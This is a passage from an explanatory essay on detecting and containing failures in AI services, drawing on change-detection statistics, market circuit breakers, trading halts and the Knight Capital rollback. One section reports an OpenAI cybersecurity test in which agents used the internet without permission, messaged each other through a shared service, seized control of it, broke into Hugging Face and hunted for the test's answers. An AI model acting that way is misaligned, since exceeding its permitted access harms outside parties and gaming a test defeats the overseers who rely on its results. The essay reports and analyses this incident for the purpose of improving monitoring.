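Here *x* is the system's distance from its normal state on day *t*, and φ is the fraction of that distance that remains a day later. The effect of a shock halves in a day if φ is 0.5, but takes more than six days to halve if φ is 0.9. An observer can estimate φ from the correlation between each day's value and the next, and watch whether it rises towards one. The variance of *x* also rises with φ, because the effects of old shocks last long enough to add to those of new ones. It roughly quadruples as φ goes from 0.5 to 0.9.

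Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical*, looked for this pattern in the Dow Jones index before the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008. The correlation between successive days rose weakly or not at all, as it did in two other American indexes and two European ones. But the variance rose strongly before each of the four Dow Jones crashes. The researchers infer that the pushes grew stronger until one carried the ball over the edge, and that the valley was not getting shallower.

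Under that explanation, a crash can come without warning, because a single very large shock can hit a stable system in which nothing has changed beforehand. In two economic models that Guttal and colleagues ran, crashes of this kind typically had no early signal.

Rising variance is also a poor guide to timing. In 115 years of Dow Jones data, the researchers found 16 episodes in which it rose strongly. Nine came before a crash or a smaller crisis, and seven were false alarms. The useful warnings came three months to five years ahead. An investor who sold at the signal before the 2000 crash would have missed most of the preceding boom.

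If AI services behave similarly, an operator has reason to investigate when a service's daily rate of bad answers starts to vary more, but not yet to halt.

### The signals before the Hugging Face intrusion

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had much plainer warnings. Its agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, about two weeks after a security alert drew attention to them. The break-in happened during internal testing, not in a public release. OpenAI was measuring how well two models, an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, could find and exploit security flaws, and had deliberately switched off some safeguards. The agents were trying to solve the test, often by looking for its answers elsewhere.

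The table follows the account in OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages through a shared internal service, and agents using the internet without permission | Research continued |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network activity, which staff traced to the cybersecurity test | On-call staff judged that stopping the run was not required |
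| 4–5 July | The shared service failed under the agents' activity, and responders found that someone had gained unauthorised control of it | Staff took the service offline, then rebuilt it with tighter access |
| 7 July | None | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, which OpenAI did not detect | None |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a security incident | OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask about its own data |
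| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's internal systems | Staff investigated |
| 20 July | Evidence linked OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face's incident | OpenAI stopped the test and began containment |

The alert came on 19 July, eight days after the intrusion began, and it came from separate activity directed at OpenAI's own systems. Staff connected the two a day later, when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already noticed the intrusion and made it public.

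Earlier in the summer, OpenAI had trouble understanding what its staff and tools had already detected. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know how significant the messages between agents were. As with the expert testers' doubts about GPT-4o, people had noticed something odd, but there was no rule for what to do next. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

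Hindsight makes the signals look clearer. Some unusual network activity is expected in a test of hacking ability. How much the alert of 27 June should have worried the staff depends on how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless.

OpenAI says the safeguards it uses in its products would have caught the behaviour. When it later ran a reviewing model on records of the incident, the model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. In another experiment, adding the instructions and software used in production could reduce the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure more than 100-fold. OpenAI also says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the intrusion. But OpenAI ran these checks itself, on behaviour it already knew about, so they are weaker evidence of how the safeguards would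 handle an unfamiliar failure.

### How quickly a monitor can raise an alarm

Without a warning, a monitor has to detect a failure from its effects. Suppose that in the invented service with 10 million sessions a day, a program grades a random 1% of sessions as good or bad, and normally 0.1% of those are bad. Raising an alarm at every bad session would produce about 100 alarms on a normal day, while waiting for a full day's average could delay detection by many hours.

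*Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) describes this trade-off in the usual way, with two measures. The first is the average number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed, and the second is the average delay between a real change and the alarm, usually in the worst case. The aim is to minimise the delay for a given frequency of false alarms.

The standard method is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It works as follows:

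1. Choose the normal rate of bad sessions, here 0.1%, and a higher rate worth catching, such as 1%.
2. Score each graded session by the logarithm of how much likelier its result is at the higher rate. A bad session is ten times likelier, so it scores ln 10, or 2.30. A good session is slightly less likely, so it scores −0.009.
3. Add each score to a running total, and reset the total to zero whenever it would become negative.
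4. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

At the normal rate, 1,000 sessions contain on average one bad session, which adds 2.3, and 999 good ones, which subtract about 9, so the total keeps falling back to zero. At the higher rate, every 100 sessions add on average 2.3 and subtract 0.9, so the total climbs by about 1.4. Without the reset to zero, months of good sessions would build up a large negative total, and a new failure would have to cancel all of it before the alarm could sound.

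The threshold determines how often false alarms occur. The statistician Gary Lorden showed in 1971 that a threshold of ln γ gives an average of at least γ observations between false alarms, as *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025) explains. For one false alarm per million graded sessions, or one every ten days at the invented service, the threshold is 13.8. If the total climbs by 1.4 per 100 sessions, it reaches 13.8 after about 980. In general:

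**average delay ≈ ln γ ÷ D**

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different the data look after the change. For a rate that rises from *p₀* to *p₁*, it is the average score per session at the new rate:

**D = p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))**

The formula also sets a limit for other methods. Lorden judged each method by its worst-case average delay, across all possible change times and all possible earlier data. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), he proved that CUSUM is optimal by this measure, to a first approximation, as false alarms become very rare. A better alarm rule therefore won't help much, and an operator who wants a much faster alarm needs more data or better measurements.

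The table applies the formula to the invented service at full release. Each row assumes the operator has tuned CUSUM to detect a rise of that size.

| Rise in the rate of bad sessions | Graded sessions before the alarm | Time before the alarm | Extra bad sessions in all traffic before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 36,000 | Almost 9 hours | 3,600 |
| 0.1% to 0.5% | 3,400 | 49 minutes | 1,400 |
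| 0.1% to 1% | 980 | 14 minutes | 880 |
| 0.1% to 10% | 38 | 33 seconds | 370 |

A large jump is easier to detect than a small one, and in these examples it also does less harm before the alarm. But the operator still needs time to respond. If the operator can tolerate 1,000 extra bad sessions, a jump to 1% causes 880 of them before the alarm, which leaves about two minutes to decide and act before the limit is reached.

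Grading more sessions would make detection much faster. If the service graded every session and kept false alarms to one every ten days, it would detect the jump to 1% in about 11 seconds, after 12 extra bad sessions. Reducing false alarms adds little delay, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of γ. With one false alarm every 100 days instead of every ten, detection would take only a sixth longer.

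The formula is approximate, and for events this rare it gives a higher threshold than necessary. In practice, false alarms would occur much less often than once per million graded sessions, so an operator could use simulations to find a lower threshold and detect failures sooner.

Detection time also depends on the size of the rise the monitor is set up to detect. If it is set for a rate of 1% but the true rate is 0.2%, its total still tends to fall, and the alarm would probably take days instead of hours. An operator can deal with this by running several versions of the monitor side by side, each set for a different rate.

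The simple calculation treats sessions as independent, which they often aren't. Users share prompts, and one faulty server can spoil a series of answers. In 1998, the statistician Tze Leung Lai extended the theory to observations that depend on earlier ones. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that monitors of language models need such methods. It recommends analysing whole interactions instead of single answers, and using continuous alarms to detect abrupt shifts in safety, how often a model refuses requests and how well its confidence matches its accuracy.

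### Failures that nobody measures

Every figure in the table is for a grader that makes no mistakes. If the grader wrongly marks 1% of good sessions as bad, a jump in the true rate from 0.1% to 1% raises the measured rate from about 1.1% to 2%, a much smaller relative increase. The monitor then needs about 4,700 graded sessions to detect the change instead of 980, and the delay grows from 14 minutes to 68. If the grader instead never marks a good session as bad but catches only 30% of bad ones, the delay is 47 minutes.

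If the grader doesn't measure the behaviour that changed, its results are the same before and after the failure. *D* is then zero, and no amount of data will reveal the problem. This is probably why the real cases took so much longer to detect than the table suggests. OpenAI needed about three days to recognise GPT-4o's flattery, and Anthropic's serving faults lasted for weeks. Both companies had far more than 980 sessions to examine, but they lacked a measurement that the failure would change, and a sudden failure is most dangerous without one.

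An operator can add many more measurements without slowing detection much. A hundred separate monitors, each with a false alarm every ten days, would produce about ten false alarms a day. Raising each threshold from 13.8 to 18.4 would bring the total back to one every ten days, and the monitor for a jump to 1% would then take about 19 minutes to detect it instead of 14. Choosing the right hundred things to measure and building graders that recognise them is much harder than controlling the false alarms.

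### Checking whether the model has changed

Another approach is to test whether the model still answers as it did before, rather than whether its answers have become harmful. This avoids the need to list every possible failure. Researchers developed these tests mainly for customers, who use a model through a provider's interface and can't see what runs behind it. Providers can change the model, its settings or the hardware without telling anyone.

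*You've Changed* (2025) describes a test that sends the same prompts at different times and statistically compares the responses. It can detect a switch to a different model, some subtle attacks that alter the model's instructions, and a change in the mix of models a provider uses. However, it needs fairly large samples of text.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper test. Some interfaces return the probabilities that the model assigned to its most likely next tokens. The researchers send the single letter "x", request one token in reply and record those probabilities. These vary slightly even when nothing has changed, partly because the provider processes each request alongside others, so the test compares averages over many requests. In experiments with small open models, it could detect a single step of further training.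 At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two alternatives.

The researchers then checked 189 model services from ten providers every hour for more than four months, and found 37 suspected changes that the providers had not announced. None were in OpenAI's 19 services, and 34 involved models with openly published weights. The researchers had asked several providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply, and two said they could not share details, though one added that it made changes regularly. The 37 changes are unconfirmed, so some may be false alarms.

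The method checks hourly, but it compares one 24-hour window with the next, so a clear result may take up to a day. Chauvin and colleagues suggest CUSUM as a possible improvement. Only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the probabilities the method needs.

A newer test, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only the text of the answers. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice. The temperature, which controls how random each token choice is, is set to its minimum. The model then answers an ordinary prompt with the same token every time, and a small change to its weights usually doesn't alter that. Its answer to a border input varies between requests, but even a tiny change to the weights can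 break the tie, so that the model always gives the same token.

The researchers find border inputs by sending random short prompts three times each and keeping those that produce different answers. They sample each chosen prompt 50 times as a reference, and later send it three times per check. Three identical answers to one prompt are weak evidence of a change, because a prompt with two equally likely answers would produce them by chance a quarter of the time. The probability that five such prompts would all do so by chance is about one in 1,000.

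In a 23-day trial, the test detected lasting changes in 8 of 53 services. One change matched a public notice that the provider had replaced the model with an entirely different one. To rule out temporary variation, the researchers counted a change only if the new pattern lasted at least four days. A four-day wait is reasonable for auditing providers but much too slow to limit harm from a sudden failure.

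A provider could run such tests on its own servers, where they might catch a faulty compiler or a wrong setting that no grader was designed to detect. They would be less useful for a fault that affects few requests. Anthropic's routing error initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model. At that rate, an hourly probe would have reached the wrong server only about once every five days.

A detected change may be harmless, and these tests don't identify what changed, so someone has to investigate before deciding whether to roll it back. The tests would also miss a harmful new use of an unchanged model, as with Grok's image editing.

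## What happened when markets were halted?

An operator who detects a failure can often stop the system before anyone knows the cause. American stock exchanges have had rules for halting trading since 1988, the year after the 1987 crash. Most of the detailed accounts published by officials credit halts with giving buyers time to return. But a halt also prevents people from selling, and some may rush to sell before it starts. When economists compared halted shares with similar ones that kept trading, they found that prices moved more after a halt.

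### The rules now in force

A market-wide circuit breaker stops trading in all American shares and share options at once if the S&P 500 falls too far below its previous close. It is meant to stop trading in an orderly way when buyers may be about to run out. *Critical Market Crashes* gives another argument for halts, that brokers can use the time to contact clients, take new instructions and collect more cash to back their positions.

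Price bands apply to one share at a time. Under limit up-limit down rules, nobody can trade a share outside a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. The band is 5% either side for most shares in large companies and 10% for most others, with wider bands for shares priced at $3 or less. According to *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, the bands double for large companies in the last 25 minutes of the trading day. Price bands are meant to prevent trades at absurd prices while letting trading continue at reasonable ones.

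Because each band follows a recent average price, it limits how fast a price can fall but not how far. A share that falls steadily by 1% a minute is only about 2.5% below its five-minute average, so it stays within a 5% band. It could lose 26% in half an hour without triggering a trading pause.

Individual exchanges also have their own pauses. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), which runs the main market in S&P 500 futures, uses "velocity logic" to pause trading for a few seconds when prices move very fast. According to a CME passage quoted in CQG's *Introduction to the CME Globex Velocity Logic* (2023), no trades take place during the pause, but traders can enter, change and cancel orders, which should help them find a sensible price.

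The table gives the current thresholds for the market-wide breaker, from NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024), and for energy and metals, from CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers*.

| Halt | Trigger | What stops, and for how long |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide breaker, levels 1 and 2 | S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% from the previous close, between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m. | All US shares and share options, for at least 15 minutes, at most once a day at each level |
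| Market-wide breaker, level 3 | S&P 500 falls 20% at any time of day | The same markets, until the next trading day |
| Limit up-limit down | A share's orders stay stuck at the edge of its band for 15 seconds | That share, for five minutes |
| CME energy and metals breakers | Price moves 10% within 60 minutes | That market, for two minutes |
| CME velocity logic | Price moves very far in a very short time | That contract, for a few seconds |

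One short pause is not always enough. When S&P 500 futures reopened after an unusual midweek closure in December 2018, velocity logic interrupted trading 40 times in six minutes, according to BloombergQuint's *Flood of U.S. Futures Selling Forces CME Group to Halt Trading*. The futures still fell nearly 2% in the first two minutes.

### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

One of the most successful market halts lasted five seconds, on 6 May 2010. That afternoon, a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, a popular type of S&P 500 future, worth about $4.1 billion. Its computer program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. According to Liberty Street Economics (2012), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, high-speed traders began rapidly buying and selling the contracts among themselves, which increased the volume and caused the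 program to sell faster.

By 2:45:28 p.m., the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. CME's system then paused the market because the next trades would have set off a series of stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. Those sales could have pushed the price down by more than six points, or about 0.6%, and set off more stop-loss orders. New buy orders arrived during the pause. The price steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 it had almost returned to its level before the fall.

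*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, helps explain why buyers had run out. It uses records of every E-mini trade to study the firms that normally buy from sellers and soon resell. Over the four days covered, these firms' combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts. They could absorb only a small part of a 75,000-contract sale, so the price had to fall until other investors wanted to buy.

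According to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staffs of the futures and securities regulators, the fund kept selling as the price recovered and finished at around 2:51. The market therefore recovered because buyers came back, and the pause had given them time to do so. At such low prices they might have come back without the pause, though perhaps only after a deeper fall.

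The pause covered only the futures. Many individual shares kept falling, and between 2:40 and 3:00 more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in any share whose price moved too fast, but other exchanges could keep trading it at full speed. According to CME Group's account of the day, shares in Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture kept falling after the New York exchange slowed trading in them, because orders went to venues that may have had fewer buyers.

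CME had an interest in this explanation, since the crash appeared to have begun in its market. The regulators' staff also recorded the opposite view, that the slowdowns attracted buyers who absorbed some of the selling. They did not decide between the two in their preliminary report.

The market-wide circuit breaker did not trigger. It was then based on the Dow Jones index, which fell by about 9%, short of the 10% needed for the first halt. Even a larger fall might not have triggered it, because the first-level halt did not apply after 2:30 p.m. Regulators afterwards approved lower thresholds and a later cut-off, replaced the Dow with the broader S&P 500, and introduced halts for individual shares.

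### More than 1,200 pauses on 24 August 2015

The new price bands had their hardest test on 24 August 2015, after a sharp fall in Asian markets. That morning they triggered 1,278 pauses, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each. Most of these products are funds (ETFs) that hold a basket of shares and are traded like a share. ICI, the fund industry's trade association, says that some pauses came within a minute of a fund's opening or reopening.

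An ETF's price normally stays close to the value of the shares it holds because dealers profit from any gap. If the fund is cheaper than its shares, they buy the fund and sell the shares. To do this, they need to know what the shares are worth and be able to trade them. Markets Media's *SEC Eyes LULD* quotes Mary Jo White, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), explaining that the two prices can diverge if the underlying market becomes disorderly or dealers stop trading.

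Both problems arose that morning. The New York Stock Exchange opened many shares late, partly because designated market makers, the trading firms that run its opening auctions, handle some of them by hand on volatile days. By 9:35, five minutes after the usual start, it had opened only 38% of the S&P 500 companies listed there, according to an SEC research note whose summary appears in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. The note also found that in the opening minutes, exchange-traded products had over 90% fewer shares than usual on offer near the current price.

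Late openings don't fully explain the volatility in ETFs. InvestmentNews points out that a large fund tracking the Nasdaq 100 was also extremely volatile, although all Nasdaq's shares had opened on time. In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, Gerig and Murphy (2016) found that 302 of 1,569 ETFs (19.2%) moved far enough to trigger a pause. They attributed the extreme prices to a surge in trading combined with a withdrawal of buyers and sellers.

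The market-wide breaker failed to trip because its measure of the market was out of date. The official S&P 500 used each share's price on its main exchange. If a share had not opened there, the index used Friday's closing price, even if the share was already trading for much less elsewhere. If shares making up 35% of the index are still at Friday's prices and the rest have fallen by 8%, the index shows a fall of only 5.2%, below the 7% threshold. On 24 August, the official index fell by 5.2% at most, while the shares held by the largest S&P 500 fund lost 8% of their value at recent trading prices.

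That fund reached its low by 9:35 and was back above its opening price by 9:40, without a market-wide halt. This makes the 2010 recovery harder to interpret, because a market short of buyers for a few minutes can recover without a halt.

### China's four-day circuit breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 4 January 2016. A move of 5% in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, halted trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% closed the market for the day. The times in SHINE's *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?* show how quickly the index reached 7% after the first halt. On the first day, it had fallen 5% by 1:12 p.m., and trading should have resumed at about 1:27. By 1:33 the fall had reached 7%. On 7 January the index hit 5% at about 9:42 a.m. and 7% at around 10:00, so investors had roughly 15 minutes to trade that day.

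The China Securities Regulatory Commission suspended the breaker that night. By then, share prices in Shanghai had fallen 12% since the end of December, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute at the Bank of Finland. SHINE's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker* reported that the commission denied the breaker was the main cause of the fall, but said it had a "magnet effect", with investors selling faster as the index neared a threshold. Analysts quoted in Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) thought the thresholds were too low and too close together.

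The Shanghai market rose by almost 2% on the day after the circuit breaker was suspended. That fits the theory that the breaker had been driving prices down, but a single day's rise after a steep fall is weak evidence.

The United States had made a similar mistake in 1997. On 27 October the Dow fell by 350 points, which triggered a 30-minute halt at 2:36 p.m. Trading resumed at 3:06, and by 3:30 the index had lost another 200 points. This triggered a second halt, which closed the market for the day because less than an hour of trading remained. The exchanges had set the thresholds at 350 and 550 points at the start of the year, when they represented falls of about 5.4% and 8.5%. As share prices rose, the same number of points became a smaller percentage.

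The SEC's staff later noted that the market had fallen as far as the first threshold on 11 other days since 1945, and found little evidence that buyers had been running out. The exchanges switched the thresholds to percentages and raised them to 10%, 20% and 30%. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) covers the history of the thresholds and the halts of 2020.

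| Day | Fall at first halt | Fall at second halt | Time between reopening and second halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 27 October 1997 | 4.5% | 7.2% | 24 minutes |
| China, 4 January 2016 | 5% | 7% | About 6 minutes |
| China, 7 January 2016 | 5% | 7% | About 3 minutes |
| United States, four days in March 2020 | 7% | 13%, not reached | No second halt |

In the first three cases, the second threshold was less than three percentage points away, and reaching it closed the market until the next day. This gave anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt good reason to do so quickly.

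### Four halts in March 2020

The market did not reach any of the current American thresholds for halting trading from 2012 until the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, when it hit the first one four times in eight trading days.

| Date in March 2020 | Time of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
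| 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The index fell further after every halt, and on three of the four days it closed below the level at which trading had stopped. If the index were equally likely to close above or below that level, there would be a 31% chance of it closing below on at least three of the four days, so this record doesn't establish that the halts failed. But the further falls show that a halt gives little protection against a decline caused by real news. In this case, the World Health Organization had just declared a pandemic, and much of the American economy was shutting down.

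The halts worked well mechanically. The exchanges promptly halted more than 9,000 securities, and every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. On average, the opening and reopening auctions combined were about as large as ordinary opening auctions in January, so the halts did not seem to drive buyers and sellers away.

Coordination with the futures market was less smooth. CME did not receive the stock exchanges' automatic signal, so its staff joined a conference call and stopped trading by hand. This took about a minute each time, and around 4,400 contracts traded during these delays. Before three of the halts, S&P 500 futures had already fallen 5% overnight, the limit below which they could not trade, so traders could not use them to judge how much further shares might fall at the open. CME has since widened the limit to 7%, and it now reopens its S&P 500 futures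 five minutes before the stock market.

The Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Its main evidence is that the volatility of prices, measured from dealers' second-by-second quotes, fell soon after each reopening. It settled at about the level of other days in that turbulent spring, which for most shares was still well above January's. The group consisted of the exchanges and industry regulators that run the system, advised by large trading and investment firms, so it was partly assessing its own work.

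The price bands can slow a recovery as well as a fall. After most of the market-wide halts, they paused more shares for rising too fast than for falling too fast.

### Does a threshold attract prices?

Subrahmanyam gave the magnet effect a theoretical basis in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994). In his model, some investors need to trade and would prefer to spread their orders over time. As the price nears a threshold, they trade immediately because they may not be able to trade later. Their orders move the price further and make a halt more likely. In a version with two markets, a halt in the main market also sends traders to the smaller one, much as CME described for Procter & Gamble.

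*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, reaches a similar result with a different model. In it, optimistic investors borrow from pessimistic ones to buy extra shares, which is reasonably safe as long as they can sell when prices fall. They can't sell during a halt, so as one approaches they have to sell the shares they bought with borrowed money. Liu, Longstaff and Pan gave the same reason for limiting debt when prices can jump.

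The pessimists have to buy what the optimists sell, so the share price at the halt is whatever the pessimists will pay. Investors anticipate this, which makes prices lower and more volatile even before the threshold is close. The market then hits the threshold more often than it would without the circuit breaker. The effect is strongest when pessimists own little of the wealth, because optimists have had the most influence over the price until then.

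In this model the halt lasts for the rest of the day, as China's second halt did. The American halts at 7% and 13% last only 15 minutes, so investors have less reason to fear being locked in. The model is therefore a better guide to the 20% threshold, which closes the market until the next day. No American market has reached that threshold since the current rules began, and the Working Group drew no conclusion about it.

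Looking for a magnet effect in real prices is harder than it sounds, because a price near a threshold is more likely to hit it in any case. If a price moves randomly, without jumps or a trend, the probability that it will fall by a distance *d* within a time *t* is:

**P(hit) = 2Φ(−d / (σ√t))**

Here σ is the volatility per unit of time, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below a given value. The table shows the result for an index with a volatility of 1% an hour and one hour of trading left.

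| Distance to the threshold | Chance of hitting it within the hour |
|---|---|
| 2 percentage points | 5% |
| 1 point | 32% |
| 0.5 points | 62% |
| 0.25 points | 80% |

This calculation includes no magnet effect, yet the chance of a halt still climbs steeply as the price nears the threshold. To demonstrate a magnet effect, a researcher has to show that prices hit the threshold more often than calculated, or that trading speeds up beforehand in a way the news doesn't explain.

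China's experience is weaker evidence than it first appears. If volatility on 4 January was 5% a day, which is very high, the chance of losing another two percentage points in six minutes of trading would have been about 1%. But investors could also have changed their minds during the 15-minute halt. If opinions shifted as fast then as during trading, the relevant period is 21 minutes and the chance rises to about 18%. The second closure three days later strengthens the case, but the two days together still don't prove it.

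The evidence from America points the other way. In 2016, a committee advising the SEC cited China when it suggested raising the first threshold from 7% back to 10%. The Working Group rejected this after March 2020. It noted that the index fell by 6.07% on 11 March before recovering, and that on 16 March it stopped short of the second threshold, 13%. On the other days, it fell past 7% after the halt but nowhere near 13%, so its lows did not seem tied to either threshold.

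That argument only partly addresses the magnet effect, because where prices settled after a halt is weak evidence of whether investors had rushed to sell before it. On 16 March, the index crossed the threshold one second after the market opened, which left no time for a rush within the trading day. The best test was 18 March, when prices slid for about two hours before the halt.

A study by the World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade group, used detailed records of trades and quotes from March 2020. It found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts, according to an abstract published by John Lothian News. That is the opposite of a magnet effect. But on three of the days, the halts came so early that the result may be based on very little trading.

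Daily price limits stop a share from trading beyond a set distance from its previous close. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets (2018)* argues that trading slows as a price nears its limit. It also cites a study that found a magnet effect on the Tehran stock exchange, in which institutional investors played a larger part than others. Investors can still trade within the limit, so they have less reason to fear being trapped than they do before a full halt.

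The magnet effect is probably real in some markets, but it isn't a general feature of halts. It seems most likely when a threshold is close enough for ordinary trading to reach and the halt that follows is long.

### Halted days are not ordinary days

All these findings share the problem that exchanges halt trading on days that are already extreme, so a simple comparison can make a halt look either harmful or helpful. Volatile periods tend to last, so prices after a halt will usually be more volatile than on a normal day, even if the halt helped. But a halt starts when volatility is near its peak, so prices will usually be calmer an hour later, even if the halt did nothing.

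Comparing countries has the same weakness. *Critical Market Crashes* notes that France, Switzerland and Israel had strict circuit breakers in 1987 and some of the largest losses. The breakers might have made the losses worse, or the countries might have adopted strict rules because their markets were already fragile.

Ideally, we would compare a halted market with the same market on the same day without the halt. Lee, Ready and Seguin came closer to this than most studies in *Volume, Volatility, and New York Stock Exchange Trading Halts* (1994). For each halt in an individual share, they found a "pseudohalt", a period in which trading had continued after a price move of similar size relative to the market. They also matched the two on time of day and length.

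On the first full day after a halt, trading volume was 230% higher than after a comparable period without a halt, and volatility was 50% to 115% higher. The extra volume lasted into the third day, while the extra volatility faded within hours. Both effects were larger for shares with more media coverage, but coverage didn't explain the whole difference. The results held across different kinds of halts and news.

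The matching may still be imperfect. Exchange officials chose which shares to halt, often because they knew important news was coming. Two shares can move by the same amount in an hour even if investors have much more left to learn about one of them, so some of the extra volatility could come from the news rather than the halt. Even so, the study is hard to reconcile with the claim that halts generally calm prices.

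In *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (2019), Hautsch and Horvath used Nasdaq's order records to study the automatic pauses introduced after the flash crash. Their difference-in-differences design compared the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group over the same period, to remove anything that influenced both equally. Pauses tended to break short-term price trends and helped prices reflect new information. But afterwards volatility rose and the spread, the gap between dealers' best buying and selling prices, widened. The rule also changed how traders behaved before a pause, as Subrahmanyam had predicted.

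A market-wide halt is harder to study this way because it stops trading in every American share at once, leaving no similar shares still trading for comparison. There are also very few cases. Since 1962, the S&P 500 has fallen at least 7% below its previous close on only 16 days, including the four days of the March 2020 halts.

*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* uses a difference-in-differences design to study the halts of March 2020. It finds that volatility and spreads increased immediately after trading resumed, but that trading volume also rose and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen most. The paper concludes that the halts helped to stabilise the market. Its results support the narrower claim that buyers returned even though prices were more volatile and trading cost more.

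The World Federation of Exchanges' study was more positive. The group announced it in May, two years after the halts, in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*. According to the abstract, share returns stabilised and selling pressure eased once trading resumed. The evidence on trading costs is less clear. They fell after the halts according to the abstract, but Investment Executive reported that the published paper found wider spreads, which usually mean higher costs.

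These studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they measure different things over different periods. Several find both better-informed prices and higher volatility. Heavy trading after a halt can produce both, as investors act on what they have learned and the price moves to a new level. An exchange might count that as a success if it wants accurate prices, but not if it wants calm.

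### What a halt achieves

The strongest case for halts is that they give investors time, which matters most when prices are falling because buyers are briefly missing, as in the futures market in 2010. If investors have good reason to think that shares are worth less, a halt won't bring the old price back, but it can still let them gather information and place orders, so that trading restarts at a price that reflects many people's views. The reopenings of March 2020 were orderly in this sense, even though prices then fell further. On the evidence so far, halts can't be relied on to reduce volatility.

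A halt also leaves earlier trades in place. Cancelling them is a separate decision with its own rules. After the flash crash, the exchanges cancelled trades made at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40 p.m., so someone who had sold a share during the crash at half its 2:40 p.m. price still had the loss.

Cancelling trades can also create new losses. Suppose a dealer bought shares at a very low price during the crash and quickly sold them elsewhere for more. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, the dealer has sold shares it no longer owns and must buy them back, probably at a higher price.

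## What can a rollback not undo?

Rolling back software doesn't repair damage already done, and it can spread the failure it was meant to stop. Similarly, a stock exchange that cancels trades after a crash can leave some traders worse off. Sometimes there is no suitable earlier version of the software to restore. Even when a rollback works, some users may object because they have grown attached to the version it removes.

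### How Knight Capital's rollback made a failure worse

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker responsible for about a tenth of trading in American shares, lost control of its order router for 45 minutes. It ended up losing more than $460 million. The router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings, traces the failure to code that the firm had stopped using nine years earlier:

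1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005, it moved the counter that told Power Peg to stop once it had traded enough shares. Nobody tested Power Peg again.
3. In 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight intended to delete Power Peg at the same time.
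4. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers a day. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked.
5. On 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and so kept sending orders.
6. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven good servers. Flagged orders kept arriving, and now they started Power Peg on those servers too.

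The router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The old code had been harmless only because no order carried the flag that activated it. When staff restored the earlier software, incoming orders still carried the flag. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the trades whatever their cause. An AI service could fail in a similar way if its operator restored an older model but kept a system prompt or tools written for the newer one.

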